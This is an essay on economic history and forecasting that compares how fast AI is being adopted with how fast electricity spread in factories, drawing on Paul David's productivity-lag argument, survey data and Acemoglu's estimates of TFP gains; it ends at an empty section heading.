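# Does AI spread faster than electricity did? Testing Paul David's productivity lag

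## What Paul David said about electricity's forty-year delay

In his short 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economic historian Paul A. David described how electric motors did little for the productivity of American factories until the 1920s, although the country's first central power stations had opened in the early 1880s. He thought that computers, which firms had bought in great numbers without any visible gain in productivity, might be partway through a similar delay. Economists now disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) faces one too. In that debate, people often fail to distinguish between how fast firms and workers adopt AI, how soon that use raises productivity, and how large the gain is.

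David was answering the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists worried most about total factor productivity (TFP), output relative to labour and capital inputs combined. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) put US TFP growth at about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, and at 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Some economists blamed the statistics, which miss many new products and improvements in quality. Others thought that enthusiasts had oversold the computer. David believed the computer's promise was real but that the economy would need decades to reorganise around it, though he accepted that the other explanations each had some truth.

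His argument rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, which is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions by its users. Steam, electricity and computing are the standard examples. Diffusion is the spread of such a technology through an economy, measured by how many use it or by how much of the work it does. The adoption lag is the time from the technology's introduction until it reaches a stated share of users or of work. The payoff lag is the time from its introduction until it visibly raises productivity growth. Complementary investment, which comes between adoption and payoff, is the spending on redesign, training, data and new routines that a technology needs before it raises productivity growth.

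### The dates

David measures the delay from 1881, the year of Thomas Edison's first central generating stations for electric light. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors still supplied well under 0.5% of the horsepower that drove machinery in American factories. Their share was roughly 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts it at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

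Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Over that decade, factory output rose by 64%, while hours worked fell by 5% and capital input rose by only 8%, according to figures that Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, took from the economist John Kendrick.

The adoption lag was about 38 years if the stated share is half of factory drive. The payoff lag was about the same, which is where the "forty years" comes from. The payoff date is less precise than the adoption date because David and Wright had no annual TFP series and compared whole decades. As a check, they used labour productivity (output per hour worked), whose trend growth rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–29.

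The surge was also broad, with TFP growth accelerating in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. David and Wright use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "yeast" growth, which occurs everywhere at once, and "mushroom" growth, which appears in scattered spots. Harberger found mushroom growth in the American economy of the 1970s and 1980s. Growth in the 1920s looked like yeast, which suggests a common cause, and electricity is a natural candidate.

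### Why factories waited

In a factory of the 1880s, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long iron or steel shaft that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft.

The earliest electric motors changed none of this. In 1895 a visitor to the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found motors in the basement beside the steam engines they had replaced, one of them turning the shafts for 1,200 looms. Devine explains that owners at first saw electricity as a way to bring power to a factory from a distant river or coal depot, and didn't change how power was distributed inside the building.

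For a large plant, replacing steam with electricity was often a bad deal. By 1891 engineers knew that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, because small steam engines wasted fuel. But large steam engines were fairly efficient, and the young electric companies either charged a great deal for large amounts of current or could not supply it. The real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. David and Wright attribute the faster decline to big central plants and regional transmission networks, and partly to politics. Regulation of utilities moved largely from town governments to the states, which made it easier for holding companies to raise capital and build across municipal borders.

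Cheap electricity alone did not make it worthwhile to convert existing factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay that applies the analogy to AI, quotes the main explanation from David's 1990 article, "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose a steam mill costs $90 to run for each batch of cloth, and a new electric mill would cost $70 to run plus $30 to repay its construction. An owner who already has the steam mill keeps it, because the money spent building it is a sunk cost and $90 is less than $100. An investor starting from nothing would also have to repay the construction of a steam mill, perhaps $25 a batch, and so chooses electricity at $100 over steam at $115. New factories therefore adopt electricity long before old ones do, and the pace depends on how quickly old plants wear out and how many new ones firms build.

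This example involves no ignorance or timidity. In *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, David (2003) recalled that he had deliberately based his early models of adoption on fully informed firms that cared only about profit. He did not think this assumption was realistic, but he wanted to show that long delays can arise even when firms are fully informed. The usual view at the time was that innovations spread slowly because news of them spreads slowly.

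Many firms that did electrify went only as far as group drive, in which one electric motor turned a short shaft for several machines. This avoided some of the friction of long shafts and let one group of machines stand idle while another worked. But the belts remained, and firms often just added motors to their existing equipment, paying for two power systems without redesigning anything.

The larger gain came with unit drive, a separate motor on each machine. Wires now carried the power, so firms could arrange machines in the order of production, and materials moved through the plant without doubling back. The walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings. A repair in one department no longer stopped the others. An owner who kept a multi-storey steam mill and replaced only the engine got very few of these benefits. The investment boom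 of the 1920s gave many firms their first good opportunity to build new factories.

### What else changed in the 1920s

David and Wright insist that technology alone does not explain the surge. The other main cause they give is the rising cost of labour. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war cut off this immigration, and legislation in the early 1920s made the change permanent. After 1920 the hourly industrial wage was 50% to 70% higher, relative to the general price level, than ten years earlier. Workers changed jobs less often and employers became choosier about whom they hired.

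The two developments had separate origins, but David and Wright think they reinforced each other. Reliable, long-serving workers are worth more in an electrified plant with a fast, continuous flow of materials, because such a plant is easy to disrupt. Individual motors also gave workers more control over their own machines. Mechanical handling of materials and Henry Ford's moving assembly line arrived in the same years. Other firms copied the assembly line freely because Ford publicised it.

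David and Wright's charts compare industries and show that those that electrified more in the 1920s tended to have larger gains in output per unit of capital. Industries with large gains in capital productivity also tended to have large gains in labour productivity. If firms had merely been replacing expensive workers with machines, we would expect output per hour to rise and output per unit of capital to fall. The charts fit David and Wright's account well, but they can't separate the effects of motors, wages and assembly lines, because all of these changed together.

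### Why the gain comes late

David also gives an arithmetical reason for a late payoff, which is that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on TFP growth only after its diffusion has passed 50%. For the proof, he refers readers to the technical appendix of his *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the 1990 argument. The reconstruction below may differ from his own steps.

Let the old method cost 1 per unit of output and the new method 1 − s, so that s is the fraction of cost saved. Let D be the share of output that comes from the new method. The average cost of a unit is then 1 − sD. With input prices constant, TFP is the inverse of average cost, and its growth rate is

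TFP growth from diffusion = s × (yearly rise in D) ÷ (1 − sD).

TFP growth depends mostly on how many percentage points D gains in a year. If diffusion follows the S-shaped logistic curve that the economist Zvi Griliches fitted to the spread of hybrid corn in 1957, that yearly gain is largest when D is 50%. The denominator shrinks as D rises, so TFP growth peaks a little later, when D is about 53% if s is 20%, and about 59% if s is 50%. This agrees with David's claim.

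For illustration, suppose s is 20% and the electric share of factory drive stands in for D. Between 1899 and 1904 the share rose by only 1.2 percentage points a year, even though it more than doubled, so the formula gives TFP growth of 0.24% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 the share rose by 3 points a year, and the formula gives 0.7%.

The formula gets the timing right, but both figures fall far short of the observed surge of more than 5% a year. For the formula alone to produce 5%, electric factories would have needed unit costs nearly 80% below those of steam factories, which nobody believes. Cheaper power could not have delivered even the 20% saving, since Devine estimated that energy was only 0.5% to 3% of total production costs. The 20% figure already assumes that firms had reorganised their factories.

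A rise in s would explain part of the gap, and s would have risen as firms already counted as electrified moved from group drive to unit drive. If s went from 5% in 1919 to 20% in 1929, the same arithmetic yields about 1.5% a year, which is within the range of published estimates. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, reports that earlier studies, including David's, attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing TFP growth in 1919–29 to electrification. With TFP growing 5% a year, that is 1.25 to 2.5 percentage points. At least half of the surge therefore had other causes, so electrification's contribution is a better basis than total growth for forecasting what a new technology will add.

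### Other countries

If electrification mattered as much as David thought, countries that electrified later should have had their productivity surge later. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) compared manufacturing labour productivity in four countries.

| Country | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
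| United States | 1.3% (1889–1906) | 2.2% (1906–29) |
| Britain | 1.3% (1870–1913) | 2.5% (1929–37) |
| Japan | 0.9% (1896–1927) | 3.1% (1927–38) |
| Germany | 2.1% (1885–1913) | 2.8% (1925–38) |

Ristuccia and Solomou conclude that electricity spread much faster in American production than in the other three countries, and that this is why productivity accelerated first in America. Britain is the most useful comparison. Its factories could buy the same motors, yet productivity grew barely faster between 1913 and 1929 than it had before the war, and it did not clearly accelerate until the 1930s. Even then, British growth was about half the 5% a year that American factories had achieved in the 1920s. Germany does not fit the pattern so well. Its growth after 1925 was fast, but no faster than in some earlier periods, and it did not make up the ground lost during and after the war.

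*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), a later version of David and Wright's essay, adds Japan to the British comparison. In it, they accept that the effect of a new technology depends on what else is happening when it arrives. That seems right, and it weakens the case for treating the forty-year and 5% figures as properties of electricity in general, since both describe electricity in the United States.

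The same comparison complicates the American date of 1919. Ristuccia and Solomou separated the long-run trend in labour productivity from the business cycle and found that the trend accelerated between 1906 and 1924, then held steady at the higher rate. In 1906 the electric share of factory drive cannot have been far above the 11% of 1904. Some of this early rise probably reflects extra machinery per worker, which lifts output per hour without lifting TFP. In Devine's figures, output per unit of capital was still falling between 1909 and 1919 and turned up only in the 1920s. Even so, the 1919 break looks less clean in annual data than in David and Wright's decade-by-decade figures.

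### Evidence from individual factories

All of these results come from totals for whole industries or countries, because the factory-level records of the US manufacturing census for the period no longer exist. Damron instead used reports from North Carolina's Department of Labor and Printing, which asked individual factories about their power source, workforce, wages and output. One set of records covers 714 cotton mills from 1905 to 1926, and another covers factories in various other industries from 1915 to 1926.

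The factories that electrified may have been better run to begin with, which would distort the comparison. For the cotton mills, Damron followed the same mills over time, which removes the influence of lasting differences between mills but not of changes that coincided with electrification, such as a new manager. Most of the other factories were hard to trace from year to year, so Damron used statistical controls for their observable characteristics, and got similar results from the smaller number that could be traced.

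Factories that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. They also used more capital and energy, but this explains little of the rise in output per worker. David and Wright describe electrification as saving capital, which can be true even if factories used more capital per worker. In Devine's national figures for the 1920s, capital per hour worked rose by about 13% while capital per unit of output fell by about a third. Damron found no sign that mills gained by making better products or by adding night shifts. Average wages rose, but the best-paid workers gained most, and labour's share of output fell.

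Damron supports David's account of what caused the delay and adds to it. Water-powered mills were slower to switch to electricity than steam-powered ones, which Damron attributes to the money already sunk in waterworks. Corporations electrified more readily than partnerships and sole owners, probably because they could raise capital more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant helped only within about 30 kilometres, so mills farther away had to wait for the grid.

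None of this changes the timing David gave. The share of North Carolina cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, much as in the rest of the country, although this counts mills with any electric power and the national figures measure horsepower. Damron measured what factories gained by electrifying, compared with factories that had not. Some factories can gain in this way for years before enough of them electrify to affect national productivity. The study makes the lag easier to understand by showing that electrification benefited factories that could pay for it and had access to electricity.

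### What David thought the dynamo could not tell anyone

By 2000 other writers were using the dynamo's history to predict when computers would raise productivity, and David objected. The spread of computers in the late 1980s did resemble the spread of factory motors around 1900, but he thought such close numerical matches are more often coincidences than signs of a shared mechanism. He thought the history justified saying, as he had in 1989 and 1990, that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity must eventually come, let alone that the curve for electric motors could be used to predict the pace of computing. Some new methods turn out to be dead ends, and the resources firms spend on them can outweigh the gains for a time. He wrote that there was "nothing foreordained" about the process, and that its course would depend on what firms and governments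 did and what they expected of the technology.

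## How to compare the speed of AI adoption with electricity's

On most measures AI has spread faster than electricity did, but the lead ranges from more than threefold to almost nothing. It depends on the starting date, on whether we measure people, firms or work, and on what share counts as adoption.

### Starting date, unit and threshold

David measured electricity's spread from 1881, the year he gave for Edison's first central stations. An equally early starting point for AI would be 2012, the year of AlexNet, a breakthrough image-recognition program. Most people instead count from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By the spring of 2025, about half of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI (programs like ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code). That was two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch and more than twelve years after AlexNet. Electric motors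 took 38 years from 1881 to supply half of the power that drove factory machinery.

These figures measure different things, though. Breadth of use is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, and intensity is the share of work done with it. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe adds as much to breadth as someone who works with one all day. Electricity's share of factory horsepower measures intensity, and the nearest equivalent for AI is the share of working hours in which people use AI. That share was about 6% in the spring of 2026, between 13 and 14 years after AlexNet. Electric motors reached 5% of factory drive in 1899, 18 years after Edison's stations, so AI is only a few years ahead by this measure.

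The threshold matters because AI has reached more than half of people but far less than half of work. A low threshold also favours AI because anyone can try a chatbot for free, whereas a mill owner had to pay for even the first motor.

### How many people use AI

The fullest American evidence comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. Since August 2024 they have run a nationally representative online survey, which is now quarterly, of people aged 18 to 64. They ask workers whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job, and count a yes to either as use. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Generative AI Usage at Work and Home*, the survey follows the core questions, timing and structure of the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of the labour force. This helps with historical comparisons,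 because the Census Bureau used that government survey to ask about computers at work from 1984.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick and colleagues, finds that workers took up generative AI faster than the personal computer (PC), counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Generative AI's lead in overall use, over both PCs and the internet, is wider still. An earlier version of the paper found only that workers were adopting it as fast as the PC. That version put weekly use at work at 23% in late 2024, while the published version puts it at 27% for the same period. Combining a starting figure from the earlier version with a later figure from the current series would count this revision as growth, so each trend has to come from a single series.

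Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows the share of adults using AI for any purpose rising from 44.6% in August 2024 to 61.8% in May 2026. Their matching series for jobs, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, rises from 33.3% to 45.2%. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of working hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the same period.

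The newest figures, from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, show that in August 2026, 60.8% of adults used generative AI for any purpose, 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs, and it was used in 5.3% of working hours. All three figures were lower than in May. The fall may be real, or it may come from sampling or a change of method, so May is the safer end point for a trend. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists one other survey of use at work that found a recent decline and two that found continued growth.

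Daily use is much less common. In late 2024, 10% of workers used generative AI every workday. The Stanford page reports that nearly 90% of users now use it every week but only about a quarter use it every day, which would be roughly 15% of adults. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polls in which the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. That would be extraordinarily fast growth, but polls five months apart are weak evidence of a trend.

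The low share of working hours fits what workers report about individual tasks. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column on the same quarterly surveys, describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them.

### How many firms use AI

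The official US figure for AI use by firms comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks about what they did in the previous two. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% in October 2025. The figure jumped to 17% the next month, mainly because the Bureau had changed the question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) explains that the new question asked about a business's use of AI in "any of its business functions".

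Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of the official results, shows that the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 under this broader question. After an executive order, the Bureau reworded the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence". The latest figure is 25.0%, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

Other sources give far higher numbers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that issues payment cards to firms, and finds that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms were using AI. The Census figure counts a two-person shop the same as a large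 company, and large companies use AI more. Willison's averages for the autumn of 2026 are 41% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23% for those with fewer than five. Horsepower figures for electricity give big factories more weight, so the Census figure probably understates AI's progress compared with electricity's. But the executives in the *Firm Data on AI* survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week.

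### A worked comparison

One measure of adoption speed requires no starting date. Let D be the share that has adopted a technology. Then D/(1−D) is the number of adopters per non-adopter. If diffusion follows a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of this ratio, called the log-odds, rises by the same amount every year. A larger yearly rise means a steeper curve.

Factory electrification rose from 5% in 1899 to 50% in 1919, so its log-odds rose from ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 to 0, or about 0.15 a year. The share of people using AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% to 61.8% in one and three-quarter years, so its log-odds rose from −0.22 to 0.48, or 0.40 a year. The table shows the same calculation for other series, including the North Carolina cotton mills that Damron studied and the figures for computers and the internet in Esposito and Zhang.

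| What is counted | Period | Change in share | Yearly rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory horsepower from electric motors | 1899–1919 | 5% to 50% | 0.15 |
| North Carolina cotton mills using electricity | 1905–26 | 5% to 83% | 0.22 |
| US workers using a computer at work | 1984–93 | 25% to 46% | 0.10 |
| US workers using the internet at work | 1997–2001 | 16% to 42% | 0.33 |
| US adults using generative AI | Aug 2024–May 2026 | 44.6% to 61.8% | 0.40 |
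| US workers using generative AI for their job | Aug 2024–May 2026 | 33.3% to 45.2% | 0.29 |
| US firms using AI | Nov 2025–Oct 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 0.50 |
| US working hours with generative AI | late 2024–mid-2026 | 4.1% to 6.3% | 0.26 to 0.30 |

Compared with the spread of electric horsepower in factories, AI is spreading about twice as fast at work and more than three times as fast among firms. But horsepower measures how intensively factories used electricity, while most of the AI figures measure how many workers or firms use AI at all. On that broader measure, firms are adopting AI a little over twice as fast as the cotton mills adopted electric power, though this ratio is rough because the mills represent only one industry in one state.

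The best available comparison of intensity is between AI's share of working hours and electricity's share of factory horsepower, and AI's rate is nearly double. (The range in the table depends on whether the rise took seven quarters or six.) But electricity spread faster at first than it did later. Its share of factory horsepower went from under 0.5% at the end of the 1880s to 5% in 1899, a rate of at least 0.23 a year. AI's share of working hours is about 6%, close to electricity's share in 1899, so the 1890s may be the fairer comparison. AI's lead over electricity's rate in that decade is small.

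Even that lead is uncertain. Bick and colleagues could only estimate that AI assisted between 1% and 7% of working hours in late 2024, a wider range than the whole increase since. Counting those hours can also overstate AI's contribution, because AI doesn't necessarily do an hour's work in each hour someone spends using it, whereas a motor supplied all of the horsepower credited to it. But the measure also leaves out work that AI does while nobody is using it, which understates its contribution.

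If the log-odds of AI's share of working hours kept rising by 0.26 to 0.30 a year, AI would be used in half of working hours between 2035 and 2037. This assumes that the share could eventually approach 100%. Electric motors did come to drive nearly all factory machinery, but the surveys found no AI use in tasks such as driving trucks or taking samples from patients. If AI's maximum share is lower, its growth would slow sooner.

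### David's answer about computers

David met the same objection in the 1990s, when critics said that computers were spreading too fast for electricity to be any guide. Electric motors took 25 years to go from 0.5% to 38% of factory drive. Computers took only 18 years to make the same rise as a share of the services American businesses got from all their equipment. David replied that this was the wrong comparison, because the computer figure allowed for improvements in quality, while the electrical figure did not separate out the motors that mattered most for productivity, the ones driving tools and machines on the factory floor. The share of horsepower from these "secondary" motors grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, almost the same rate as the computer share between 1979 and 1997 (26.4%).

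The near-perfect match is less impressive than it looks, partly because David had no computer figure for 1997 and extended the trend of the early 1990s to get one. Compound growth rates are also high for any share that starts near zero. At 26% a year, a share grows about 33-fold in 15 years, so secondary motors can't have supplied more than about 3% of horsepower in 1899. In the original figures, the log-odds rose by 0.26 a year for computers and 0.19 for motors, so computers spread about a third faster. A difference of that size doesn't refute David's claim, which was only that electricity's history remained relevant. The log-odds of AI's share of working hours are now rising at close to the computer rate.

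### Four technologies on one clock

Esposito and Zhang try to settle the starting date by counting years from the same stage in the development of electricity, the PC, the internet and AI. They distinguish a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard, and start from the first usable product. For electricity this is the 1896 transmission line from Niagara Falls, for PCs the first mass-market machines of 1977, and for the internet its commercial opening in 1995. For generative AI they choose GPT-2, a text-generating program that OpenAI released in February 2019.

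Counted this way, generative AI reached 45% of workers after seven years. The internet reached 42% after six, and computers took 16 years to reach 46%. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI's diffusion at work has been fast but has a precedent. At home, generative AI reached between 39% and 45% of adults by its fifth and sixth years. Home internet access also reached that level in its fifth year, while PC ownership took 22 years and household electric service took 26.

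The size of AI's lead over the PC depends heavily on the starting date. Measured from the breakthroughs (the microprocessor in 1971 and AlexNet in 2012), computers took about 22 years to reach the same level of use at work that AI reached in about 13 and a half. Measured from the mass-market products (the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022), computers took 12 years and AI three and a half. AI's lead is therefore anywhere from 1.6-fold to more than threefold on the same usage data.

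The choice of starting date can reverse the result for electricity. Esposito and Zhang note that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after Niagara in 1896. Seven years after GPT-2, AI's share of working hours was about 6%, which puts AI slightly behind. But counting from Niagara makes electricity's spread look faster than it was, because factories had been installing motors before then and those motors are part of the tenth. GPT-2 is also a doubtful match for the Apple II, which people bought and used in large numbers.

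### McAfee's case for a shorter lag

In *Generally Faster*, a paper drafted for the January 2024 meeting at Davos, Andrew McAfee argued that AI will raise productivity sooner than electricity did. McAfee, a management researcher at MIT, was then a visiting fellow at Google. He accepted the forty-year delay for electricity but expected the effects of generative AI to begin within the decade.

He first argues that a new AI system runs on computers and networks that customers already have, so a company can offer it worldwide as quickly as it can publish a web page. AI therefore avoids one cause of electricity's delay, the wait for cheap power from regional grids.

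McAfee also expects firms to build complementary tools quickly, because modern software is modular, has standard connections and is delivered online. If so, the sunk costs that kept steam mills running should matter less, since a firm can add AI without scrapping a building. But old software can be a sunk cost too. David noted in 2000 that companies had spent decades adding to their mainframe programs without rewriting them to take full advantage of faster machines. Some obstacles to AI also have little to do with software. Bick and colleagues observe that adoption is far lower than predicted in occupations that handle sensitive records. For example, the content of their work suggests that about 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants should be using AI, but only 17% do.

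McAfee argues that generative AI also spreads quickly because people can use it by talking to it. This helps to explain why so many have tried it, but it is weaker evidence about productivity gains, because even fully informed firms can have good reasons to wait, as in David's early models. People also still have to learn how to use it well. Bick and colleagues found that workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks, and the researchers think this is partly because learning and experimenting take effort.

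McAfee thought the best reason was that gains had already appeared. In one study, call-centre workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour, and the improvement began within a month. But electricity also brought early savings, through group drive. The PC is a closer cautionary example. David argued that it made documents look better and gave individuals new abilities, but did little to change how groups worked together. McAfee agrees that the greatest benefits will come from redesigning whole organisations, and in early 2024 he thought this was "just starting". His evidence makes a short adoption lag likely, but a short payoff lag also requires organisations to redesign quickly, and his case that they will is mainly a forecast.

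### Hanson's reply, and whether AI can deploy itself

In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes and rejects McAfee's argument from *A new report explores the economic impact of generative AI* (McAfee, 2024). "GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology. Hanson says that steam, electricity and PCs all required firms to reorganise their processes and build complementary capital, and that AI will too. He thinks AI's use of ordinary language and its online availability are a small part of what it takes to create economic value. He recalls that enthusiasts in the late 1990s promised fast change from the internet, which did have large effects but took much longer than they had said. He expects AI to take decades to show up in figures such as GDP growth.

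Hanson is forecasting the payoff from AI, so rapid adoption is not evidence against his view. The internet supports it, since it spread through workplaces about as fast as generative AI has. But he is generalising from a few technologies, and he says he does not need to follow the technical details of this one. That is a weakness if AI differs from the others in a way that affects the delay.

AI may spread faster than electricity did because it can do some of the work of putting itself to use. An electric motor could not design a new factory layout or teach anyone to run it. McAfee points out that generative AI can help people learn to use it better, and a reader's comment under Hanson's post suggests that AI might one day redesign business processes itself, though the reader thought that was a long way off. A sufficiently capable system could rewrite old programs, connect them to new ones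 and draft new procedures. These are complementary investments, and if AI made them much cheaper and quicker, the payoff lag would shrink even though firms still had to reorganise. AI would be less able to reduce delays from privacy rules, liability for mistakes and the need to win customers. In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, firms that adopt AI cut their costs at once but need years to expand their sales.

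If AI were speeding its own deployment, adoption should accelerate, and among firms it has. The log-odds of the Census figure rose at about 0.3 a year between November 2025 and early May 2026, then at about 0.7 a year until early October. Firms seem not to have expected this. Their plans at the start of 2025 had predicted adoption that June quite well, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). But in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, only 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the share using it had passed 24% by October. Better products or pressure from competitors could equally have caused the acceleration. The Census question also records only whether a firm uses AI, so it would miss the redesign that electricity's history suggests matters most.

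## How to estimate the productivity gain that adoption should bring

Adoption figures measure how much work involves AI, but forecasting productivity also requires an estimate of how much AI lowers the cost of that work. Economists mostly combine the two using Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, a small cost saving raises aggregate TFP by the saving multiplied by the share of the economy it affects.

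Suppose data entry makes up 5% of all costs in an economy, and new software makes data entry 10% cheaper. The same output now costs 0.5% less, so TFP rises by about 0.5%. Firms will also respond, perhaps by collecting more data and moving clerks to other jobs, but under the theorem we can ignore these responses. In a competitive economy, firms have already spread their spending so that the last dollar buys about as much in one task as in any other, so shifting a little money between tasks gains almost nothing. The theorem therefore requires competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and fairly small changes.

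When the saving is small, the yearly gains in the diffusion formula used earlier for electricity add up to roughly the saving times the final share of output, which matches Hulten's result.

### Acemoglu's estimate, factor by factor

The best-known application to AI, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), gives a very low estimate. It puts AI's contribution to American TFP at no more than 0.66% in total over a decade. This estimate is the product of four numbers.

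Acemoglu estimated that tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of American work, weighted by wages, and took that as their share of GDP. He used ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rate how much of each of some 19,000 job tasks AI could do, either directly or through software that might be built on it. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it.

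In a study of computer vision, Svanberg and colleagues estimated that 23% of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years, and that automating the rest would cost more than it saved. Acemoglu had no similar estimate for language models, so he applied the 23% to every exposed task, which he concedes is "not an innocuous step". Multiplying it by the 20% of tasks that are exposed gives 4.6% of all tasks that would be profitable to automate.

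Acemoglu puts the saving in labour costs at 27%, the average of the gains in two studies. In one, people with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster. In the other, the call-centre study that McAfee also cites, the gain was 14%. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster, because the AI tool had been trained extensively on exactly that kind of problem.

Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of doing a task, so a 27% saving in labour costs lowers the total cost by 14.4%.

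The whole calculation is then

TFP gain over ten years = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. For comparison, published estimates of how much electrification added to TFP growth in American factories in the 1920s range from 1.25 to 2.5 points a year.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy for it to learn. He calls a task easy if success can be measured reliably and the link between actions and results is simple, as in boiling an egg or much routine programming. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because it depends on a patient's history in complicated ways and there is no large record of correct diagnoses to learn from. On hard tasks, AI has to copy human decisions and will tend to do about as well as the average person doing the task. Acemoglu classified 73% of the exposed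 work as easy and assumed that labour savings on the rest would be 7%, half of the call-centre figure. This lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53%. He more or less says that the 7% is a guess, since hardly any hard tasks had been automated when he wrote.

GDP should rise by more than TFP because firms invest more when they become more productive. If the capital stock grows at the same rate as output, GDP rises by between 0.93% and 1.16% over the decade. With a larger investment boom, it rises by between 1.4% and 1.56%, though households would consume less to fund the extra investment.

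### Which factor is about speed

Only the 23% depends on how fast AI spreads, and even that number partly reflects the size of the eventual gain, because some exposed tasks may never be worth automating. The other three numbers describe how large the gain is once AI does the work.

Suppose instead that firms automated every exposed task within the decade. The saving on each task stays the same, so the gain is 20% × 14.4%, or 2.9%. That is over four times Acemoglu's figure, and it is the most that faster diffusion can add if nothing else changes. Spread over ten years, it adds 0.29 percentage points a year to TFP growth. If firms finished in five years, it would add 0.58 points a year for those five years and nothing after that. If they took 38 years, as long as factories took to get half their power from electric motors, it would add less than 0.08 points a year. Productivity ends up 2.9%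 higher in each case, but faster diffusion is still worth having because people enjoy the gain for longer.

AI could spread three times as fast as electric motors did and still make little difference to productivity.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's result. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs side by side. The table below starts from Acemoglu's estimate and replaces his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's one at a time.

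| Number changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain with only this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

Speed accounts for a factor of 2.2 in the disagreement, and the three numbers about size account for 4.7. The estimates differ most on the share of tasks AI can do. Acemoglu's 20% is low partly because his cut-off excludes tasks that AI could half do. Aghion and Bunel's 60% looks high. It exceeds the figure in even the most extreme scenario discussed below, although that scenario ends in 2030.

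Acemoglu's own checks change the result much less. Including the programming experiment raises the saving in labour costs to 36% and the gain to 0.89%. If the cost of computer vision fell by 10% a year, 30% of exposed tasks might be profitable to automate, and the gain would be about 0.9%.

### What the evidence of 2025–26 changes

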